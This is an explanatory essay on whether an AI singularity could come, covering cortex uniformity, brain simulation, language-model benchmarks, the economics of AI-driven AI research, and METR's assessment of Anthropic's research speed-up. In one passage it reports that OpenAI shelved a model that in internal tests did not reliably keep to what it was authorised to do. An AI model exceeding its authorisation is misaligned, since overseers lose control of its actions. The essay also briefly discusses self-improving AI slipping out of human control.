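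Narayanan said more about what could prove him wrong in a July 2026 lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*. He said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan returned to the subject after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its AI research its own models were doing. He argued that automating tasks isn't the same as automating research, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He wrote that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and release products only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. But he thinks a fully closed loop of AI improving AI could take control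 away from people, and that governments should consider regulating it.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect than the software example does. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the company's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, though with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from the public. Doubling the speed of progress is a big change, but it would lead to an explosion only if the speed kept rising.

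### Doubts about the date

Some sceptics argue that a singularity is further off than its advocates think, without disputing the conditional claim. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought a "complexity brake" would delay it, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated it turns out to be. Dettmers expected slower progress in hardware to rule out a singularity this century.

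By 2026 some technology leaders were saying that the singularity had already begun. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, notes that Elon Musk supported Sam Altman's announcement in July, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in May that humanity was only "in the foothills of the singularity". Altman had been more careful in June 2025, when he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said it was different from an AI that updates its own code without human help. Someone who thinks the July announcement was premature can still expect AI to develop full recursive self-improvement later.

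## Can the cortex be copied, and does AI need it?

The positions described so far differ first over the cortex. Byrnes and Hawkins expect researchers to discover how it learns and engineers to build machines on the same principles. Paul Allen thought this would take far longer than Kurzweil supposed. For Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky, the cortex hardly matters, because any AI good enough at designing AI would be enough.

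### Does the whole cortex learn in one way?

The idea that the cortex is uniform goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who proposed in 1978 that it consists of columns, small vertical groups of cells that all process their input in the same way. A column in a visual area would then differ from one in a motor area only in its connections. *The life of the cortical column* quotes his remark that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". Cell counts seemed to support him, with about 110 neurons in each narrow cylinder of tissue sampled from all over the cortex.

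The counts had one large exception, the primary visual cortex, which is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. In primates, it has about 270 neurons in each cylinder, compared with 80 to 120 elsewhere, according to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans*. In monkeys, some of its neurons also have simpler branches than neurons in areas further forward. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, point out that neuroscientists based their standard diagram of a cortical circuit on this unusual area. Beul and Hilgetag think it unlikely that areas with very different layers all have the same internal wiring.

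To find out whether one piece of cortex could do another's job, researchers have to change its input, because counting cells can't show this. Mriganka Sur and colleagues did this in newborn ferrets. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how they damaged a visual centre in the midbrain and cut the nerve fibres that carry sound information to the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

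The rewired auditory cortex developed patches of cells that preferred lines at particular angles, like those in visual cortex. The ferrets could also use the rewired area to tell lights from sounds, and when the researchers destroyed it, the ferrets could no longer respond correctly to the lights. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) nevertheless doubt that the area had turned into visual cortex. The ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require cells that distinguish angles. Makin and Krakauer think auditory and visual cortex already had similar circuits before the rewiring, and say it is an open question whether visual signals would have had the same effect in the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning.

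But similar circuits in different areas are close to what Mountcastle proposed. Sur's group itself suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. The ferret experiments are therefore good evidence that the sensory areas are uniform, though not that the whole cortex is.

Studies of blind people go further, because they involve language and mathematics. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the visual cortex of people blind from birth became active while they listened to sentences or did mathematics. It responded more strongly to sentences with more complicated grammar, and people with stronger responses did better on grammar tasks. Similar language tasks don't activate the visual cortex of sighted people. Some neuroscientists conclude that any part of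 the cortex can take on a wide range of functions early in life, depending on the signals it receives.

Makin and Krakauer prefer a more modest explanation. Visual areas may receive weak signals from touch and hearing in everyone, and blindness may simply strengthen these signals. Sighted people who learned to read Braille by touch, for instance, also came to use a "visual" area known for recognising written words. After surgeons removed cataracts from children as old as 12 who had been blind from birth, the children could see some things immediately and were fooled by ordinary visual illusions. That would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex. Xiao and colleagues reply that strengthening existing signals doesn't seem enough to explain why the visual cortex responds to grammar or to the difficulty of a calculation.

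Makin and Krakauer note that babies who have a stroke around the time of birth often have lifelong disabilities. If every area of the cortex could learn anything, one might expect them to recover well. Some do learn to speak normally after damage to the left side of the brain, but they rely on matching areas on the right, which help with language in healthy people too.

In *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (2023), Jorstad, Close and colleagues sorted more than a million cell nuclei from eight areas of the human cortex by which genes were active. All eight areas contained the same 24 broad classes of cell, as a supporter of uniformity would hope, but the proportions varied greatly. One class of neuron, which sends signals to structures far below the cortex, made up about 0.1% of the excitatory neurons in some areas and 5% in others. The primary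 visual cortex also had several types of neuron that the other areas lacked.

Some of these differences appear long before a baby can see. Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, mapped over 18 million cells from fetal brains. By the 20th week of pregnancy, a sharp border separated the primary visual cortex from the area next to it, although most other areas shaded gradually into one another. So the cortex doesn't start out uniform. But areas with different cells could still learn by the same rule, just as engineers use backpropagation to train artificial neural networks of different shapes.

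*An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* takes a similar view, suggesting that a layer is thicker where it has more work to do. But it defends a common circuit only for the sensory cortex, because there is evidence that the frontal cortex performs different computations. This gap is a problem for anyone who wants to build an artificial scientist or manager by copying the cortex. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) adds that the standard circuit came from recordings in cats, and that neuroscientists have made only some comparisons with other species.

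Inborn abilities are another difficulty. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and human newborns tend to look at patterns that resemble faces. Byrnes can accept this because he locates inborn behaviour mostly in the brainstem and hypothalamus and claims only that the cortex learns from scratch. Engineers might still need to imitate some inborn behaviour, because a baby that looks at faces gives its cortex much better information for learning about people.

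The cortex also depends on other structures. It constantly exchanges signals with the thalamus, and the cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Crows make tools without a six-layered cortex, using a related structure called the pallium, whose cells are arranged differently. Perhaps the six layers are just one way of building a more general circuit, in which case neuroscientists who concentrate on the layers may be studying the wrong details.

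Engineers don't need the cortex to be strictly uniform. If it uses one learning rule with settings that vary from area to area, they have more to discover than Mountcastle suggested, but far less than if every area worked differently. The evidence fits this middle position fairly well, at least for the sensory areas. It doesn't show what the learning rule is or how long it will take to find.

### Allen's complexity brake and Kurzweil's reply

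In a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, Allen argued that researchers would not find it soon enough for Kurzweil's 2045 singularity, a singularity in the sense of accelerating change. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out his reasoning that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that developers could get the software by understanding the brain, duplicating a brain or inventing something equivalent from scratch.

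Allen thought all three would take too long. Understanding the brain is slowed by the complexity brake, and The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that the task "is getting harder as we learn more". Duplicating a brain requires much of the same knowledge, since even a good scan wouldn't show how the parts behave. Allen also saw no sign that AI research was close to inventing something equivalent, or that its progress was speeding up.

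Loeb (2015), a biomedical engineer, makes a similar point in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”* by comparing brain science with astronomy. While engineers were building better rockets, astronomers were discovering that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought. Similarly, chipmakers can nearly match the brain's number of neurons with transistors, but neuroscientists have found that a neuron does far more than a transistor. Loeb still expected simple artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete.

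In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only an older essay. His main answer, like Byrnes's argument, relied on the small size of the genome. He calculated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. That is about as much as a large computer program, and far too little to specify each of the brain's 100 trillion or so connections, so most of the detail must come from repeated patterns and from learning.

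This limits how much there is to discover but not how long discovery will take, because a short recipe can be very hard to work out from the finished dish. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which supplies much of the machinery for carrying out its instructions.

Allen's argument is also incomplete because, as AI Impacts observes, he gave no measure of progress in brain science or AI that would show whether either was too slow for a singularity by 2045. Engineers also don't have to copy every detail of the brain, as Cannell argued about neurons. Allen's "complexity brake" would stop them only if the details they left out turned out to be essential.

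Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that whole brain emulation would avoid the brake, because it requires a good enough scan of the brain but no understanding of how it works. In reply to Allen's point about how the parts behave, he cited advances in functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the working brain. But each point in a typical functional MRI scan combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so the scan can't show the details of individual cells.

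### How far brain simulation has got

In July 2009, Henry Markram, head of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a brain, told a TED audience that building a human brain was possible within ten years. By 2015 his team had published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. It reproduced patterns of electrical activity found in real tissue, but it didn't perform any task. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

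In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal for the Human Brain Project, which was to receive about €1 billion over ten years. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising the project's management and narrow approach, and Markram soon lost control of it. The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, but did not simulate a human brain.

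Markram's forecast failed. The project's outcome is weaker evidence that nobody can simulate a brain, because the project had changed its goals by then. But much work remains even for animals with few neurons. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302, and its wiring diagram was published in 1986. Forty years later, researchers still can't simulate everything the worm does.

Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate the brain with very simple artificial neurons. They correctly predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar and which ones make it extend its mouthparts to feed. Their success counts against the strongest version of Allen's argument, because they lacked detailed knowledge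 of most of the individual neurons.

In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, which makes the map much more useful than a wiring diagram alone. But a human brain has more than a million times the volume of the mapped tissue.

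Some recent brain simulations sound closer to copying an individual brain than they are. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from data on many mice, so it didn't copy a particular brain as a whole brain emulation would. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain controlling a simulated body, and some enthusiasts described it as an uploaded fly. The model was based on a real fly's wiring, but nobody could check whether it behaved like that fly, because the fly had died before researchers could map its brain.

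### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect to which. It gives only a rough idea of how strong the connections are, and it doesn't show how each cell responds to its inputs or how chemicals such as dopamine alter that response. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others reacted. The reactions often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that affect cells they aren't connected to.

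Training an artificial network may fill some of these gaps. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, then adjusted the unknown quantities until it could detect motion. They used no recordings of brain activity, yet many of the artificial neurons responded much as the real ones do. The method requires a good guess about what the circuit is for, which is easier to make for a motion-detecting circuit than for most of the human cortex.

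For Byrnes and Hawkins, the learning rule is the most important thing missing from a wiring diagram. The diagram captures a brain at one moment, much as a file of weights captures a trained language model, and you couldn't easily work out from the weights alone how developers trained the model. To discover how the cortex learns, neuroscientists have to observe how its connections change. Hanson's copied minds would need the learning rule too, because workers who couldn't form new memories would be of limited use.

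### Machines that learn like the cortex

Hawkins would rather build a machine from the principles he thinks he has found than copy a brain. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at his company Numenta and is now a separate non-profit, is developing a system called Monty. Monty explores an object with a small moving sensor. Its learning modules store what the sensor detects at each location and then vote, like the columns in his theory.

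In tests published in 2025, Monty learned to recognise 77 simulated household objects and to work out which way they were facing. It could learn new objects without forgetting the old ones, which artificial neural networks often do badly, and it needed far less computation than the image-recognition network the researchers compared it with.

The results are useful, but the task suited Monty's design. Monty doesn't yet use language, write programs or make long plans. Byrnes would expect a brain-like system to look unimpressive at this stage whether or not a sudden jump was coming, so Monty's modest abilities are little evidence for or against his forecast. But a plausible theory of the cortex hasn't yet been enough to build anything close to AGI.

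### What language models do without a cortex

Language models have meanwhile acquired many of the abilities that people hoped to get from an artificial cortex. METR measures how long skilled people need for various tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

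METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't say how far the best models have gone beyond that. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A time horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for two days, because the horizon assumes a 50% success rate, which would be unacceptable in most jobs, and METR's tasks come with clearer instructions and goals than most jobs do.

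Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

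ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series Chollet started, is more relevant to the dispute about brains. Players must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that the best language model scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

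Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it with extra software features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's information. The gap between the two scores shows how much a language model's performance can depend on the software around it. A human player's brain would keep track of what had happened in the game. If ordinary software can do this well enough, developers may not need to copy how the cortex does it.

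The models are weaker where success is hard to define or check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes AI agents that did all the engineering for two research projects, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Reliability is another problem. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

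Byrnes thought language models would need new research for each new kind of work. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against this claim, since the same model can now work out many unfamiliar games. But the games are much simpler than a new job, and playing them doesn't change the model's weights, so the model needs notes or other stored text to use its discoveries later.

The mathematical results are some evidence against Byrnes's view that language models can't keep building new ideas on other new ideas, since a long proof may require that. But he was thinking of discoveries accumulated over years, and the models started with concepts that mathematicians had developed over centuries. To test his claim properly, researchers would have to let models develop a new field over a long period with little human help. His bet about an unpublished programming language would be a much easier test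 to run, and would show whether a model can master something absent from its training.

His business test is more demanding, and high benchmark scores don't show that a language model could pass it. High scores also don't contradict his prediction that language models will always be worse than people at some important things, because he doesn't say in advance exactly which things.

None of these results tests Byrnes's claims about brain-like AI, which might still need very little computation and go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. But language models already do a great deal of difficult intellectual work without learning as the cortex does. Anyone who thinks a singularity requires a cortex-like algorithm now has to explain which necessary ability language models lack, and why developers won't be able to supply it another way.

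## How strongly does AI speed up AI research?

People who think a singularity doesn't require a cortex-like algorithm usually expect it to come from AI improving AI. This section uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of that kind. Whether one can happen depends on how much AI adds to AI research and on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Good's and Yudkowsky's arguments depend on whether it can happen, but Byrnes's hardly does, since he expects a sudden takeoff even if AI never helps researchers more than a search engine does.

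### When research speeds itself up

Economists have long used a simple equation for the growth of technology, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If developers can reach the same level of ability with half as much computation, A has doubled. With R for research effort and k for a constant,

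growth rate of A = k × R^p × A^(−b)

The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. If p is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. Bostrom's formula relates effort to difficulty in much the same way.

While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(p−b). Growth speeds up if p is greater than b. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

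| p − b | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Infinitely many doublings within 41 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Growth slows down for ever |

A can't literally become infinite, because a computer could then do anything without computing. The formula also gives only about 12 hours for the 20th doubling, too little time to train and test a large model. But the first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, take nearly 40 of the 41 months. The process could therefore stop far short of infinity and still change AI enormously.

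The exponents needn't stay constant either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process need almost no computation, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. After that, progress depends on the process that AI can't improve.

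### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Whether growth would speed up depends only on the ratio p/b, known as the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and growth speeds up if the ratio is above 1. When research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so forecasters can estimate it from past growth rates.

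Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that AI systems doing AI research could make progress faster than further progress became harder. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the returns to software research at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. Their forecast also depends on how much automation initially speeds up research and how far software is from its limits.

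A middle value of 1.2 is only slightly above the threshold of 1 for acceleration, and the range extends well below it. The estimates also come from a period in which companies kept buying more chips. If the extra chips caused much of the past improvement, AI researchers limited to a fixed number of chips would achieve less than the estimates suggest.

### Would a fixed supply of chips stop the process?

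Besides ideas, AI researchers need computers to run experiments. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computation went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Suppose research effort is labour^(1/3) × computation^(2/3). With a fixed number of chips, eight times as many AI researchers produce only twice the effort. Returns of 1.2 fall to 0.4, which is too low to sustain an explosion. But better software can also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers, returns go back up to 1.2. Eth and Davidson rely partly on this effect.

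The dispute is therefore largely about how big experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the biggest they can train, the number of experiments stays much the same however good the software gets. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the dispute in 2025 with data from four leading AI companies. They found that labour could replace computation fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of the leading models.

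Training a large model also takes months. Developers can use better software to shorten the training run, which speeds up the loop, but they then can't use the same gain to train a more capable model in the original time.

Chips might also matter in another way. The research by Gundlach and colleagues that Byrnes drew on found that the biggest algorithmic gains appeared only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which ability equals the computation used in training, T, multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. Beyond that point, better algorithms would be useless until the company bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less discouraging explanation, that developers found algorithms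 suited to large models because they expected to train ever larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, developers might have looked for different algorithms and found them.

If more capable models bring in more revenue, a company can spend it on computing power and data. This wider loop may speed up progress even when software improvements alone can't, but it is slower because sales, chip production and new data centres take time.

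### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic published the best-known measurements in June 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software, and that a typical engineer there was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also regularly asks its new models to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

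These figures measure parts of research that are easy to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The speed test covers one well-defined task with an obvious score, so it can't show how much faster Anthropic finds better ways to train models. In a separate comparison of judgement, Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Judgement is closer than code output or speed to what an intelligence explosion needs, but it has improved much less.

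Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic showed only faster coding under human control, and that AGI will require new ideas. He is right that faster coding isn't AGI, but an intelligence explosion could begin before AGI if coding and experiments make up a large enough part of AI research.

Staff surveys are one way to measure the overall effect, but their results are hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who worked four times as fast without AI. Redwood considers this very unlikely. In a review published in May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing of the survey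 in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to company figures charted on Willison's weblog. The researchers presumably find AI useful, or they wouldn't use so much of it. But their research may not have sped up in proportion to their spending.

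All these companies were measuring themselves. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's June figures, which appeared days after the company filed to go public. A company selling shares has a reason to make its technology look impressive. Anthropic also has a reason to be cautious, because it has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

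In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it hadn't reached that threshold. AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its models had begun to reach the top of the scale on its most concrete tests. A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI was doing more and more of the work of developing its own successors, and he urged companies to slow down. His warning is compatible with the report, since a speed-up of less than a factor of two can still be worrying if it is growing. In a document published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

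### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues used the published figures to calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that each additional point requires software to become roughly 15% more efficient. They set the returns to research effort at 1, because software efficiency and the resources spent on research both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Reaching the next point at the same pace then takes about 15% more research effort. Progress can sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher supplies that extra effort.

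When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on how fast engineers worked. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers had become four times as productive since then, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have multiplied their productivity by about 1.09 (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating by itself, but seems to be growing.

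Naam reached the same conclusion in September 2026, but he thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, whereas going from 9% to 15% would take less than a doubling. The size of the required increase depends largely on whether the survey is accurate. If AI had made engineers only 1.5 times as productive, each point would have added about 2.6%, and the loop would have to be about six times stronger, which is within Naam's range.

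The 15% threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast software improves vary widely, and the threshold varies with them. The table keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Returns to research effort | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The lowest figure, from the study by Gundlach and colleagues, covers only the first stage of training in small models. The highest, a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, covers all the stages together. If Ho is right, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computation devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress doesn't speed up to match, the returns are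 lower and the threshold is higher.

Two of the paper's authors called the calculation "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026). They saw several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they couldn't rule out a long, rapid one. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change, and the latest models may add much more to research per point than the 2025 models did.

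The acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. AI could become very good at improving algorithms whose results a computer can check, which would raise benchmark scores, without improving as much at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in every field. Mathematics and software could then advance rapidly while much of the economy changed slowly. A narrow system might still discover a method that helps more generally, such as a way for models to keep learning while people use them, which Byrnes thinks today's language models can't do.

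### METR's look inside Anthropic

The first detailed outside check came in November 2026. Anthropic let METR, which had criticised the company's February report, examine its internal data for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

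METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed covers clearly specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. METR said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 when it analysed the data in other ways, so it is more certain that progress has sped up than by how much.

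Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or perhaps other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's warnings, that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

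Unreleased models affect the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three whose training finished between July and October. With only the public models, a single jump was more plausible. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might simply be unusually large, in which case progress could slow again after the jump. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration.

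Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it contributed little on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. The researchers had answered with little thought, and someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments and colleagues.

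If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and the pace has doubled, then the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one without the extra help from AI. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7, short of Anthropic's own threshold of two. But nobody can measure AI's share that precisely. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

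METR read both the public version of Anthropic's August risk report and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at just below two and called it "plausible" that the company had already exceeded two. Anthropic thought, however, that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

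Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended withholding it in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

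METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also removed much of the analysis behind it.

A doubled pace isn't enough to show that the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number similar to the k in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison. It concludes that AI progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, and that the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Anthropic was still adding chips during the period METR studied, so the data don't show what AI would have achieved without the extra chips.

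Companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing how they train their models. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. They also want companies to randomly give some teams extra staff and others extra computing power, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, a large workforce of AI systems doing research would soon run short of computing power.

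## How past predictions turned out

METR's figures for Anthropic cover less than three years, so they are little help in judging forecasts that reach decades ahead. People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, which gives a longer record to check. Few of them predicted a singularity in any sense, although Good and Vinge expected one soon after machines matched people. The record is therefore relevant to the dated claim but hardly at all to the conditional one.

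### Dates that have come due

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that within about fifty years a computer would fool 30% of judges after five minutes of typed conversation. No program could do so in 2000. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of such conversations, so Turing's prediction came true about 25 years later than he expected.

The founders of AI research expected faster progress. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes among its five cases the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1958 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, predicted with Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be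 able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Three years later *Life* magazine reported that he expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said he was misquoted. Simon's twenty years ended in 1985 and Minsky's "generation", on a generous reading, in the 1990s, with neither prediction fulfilled.

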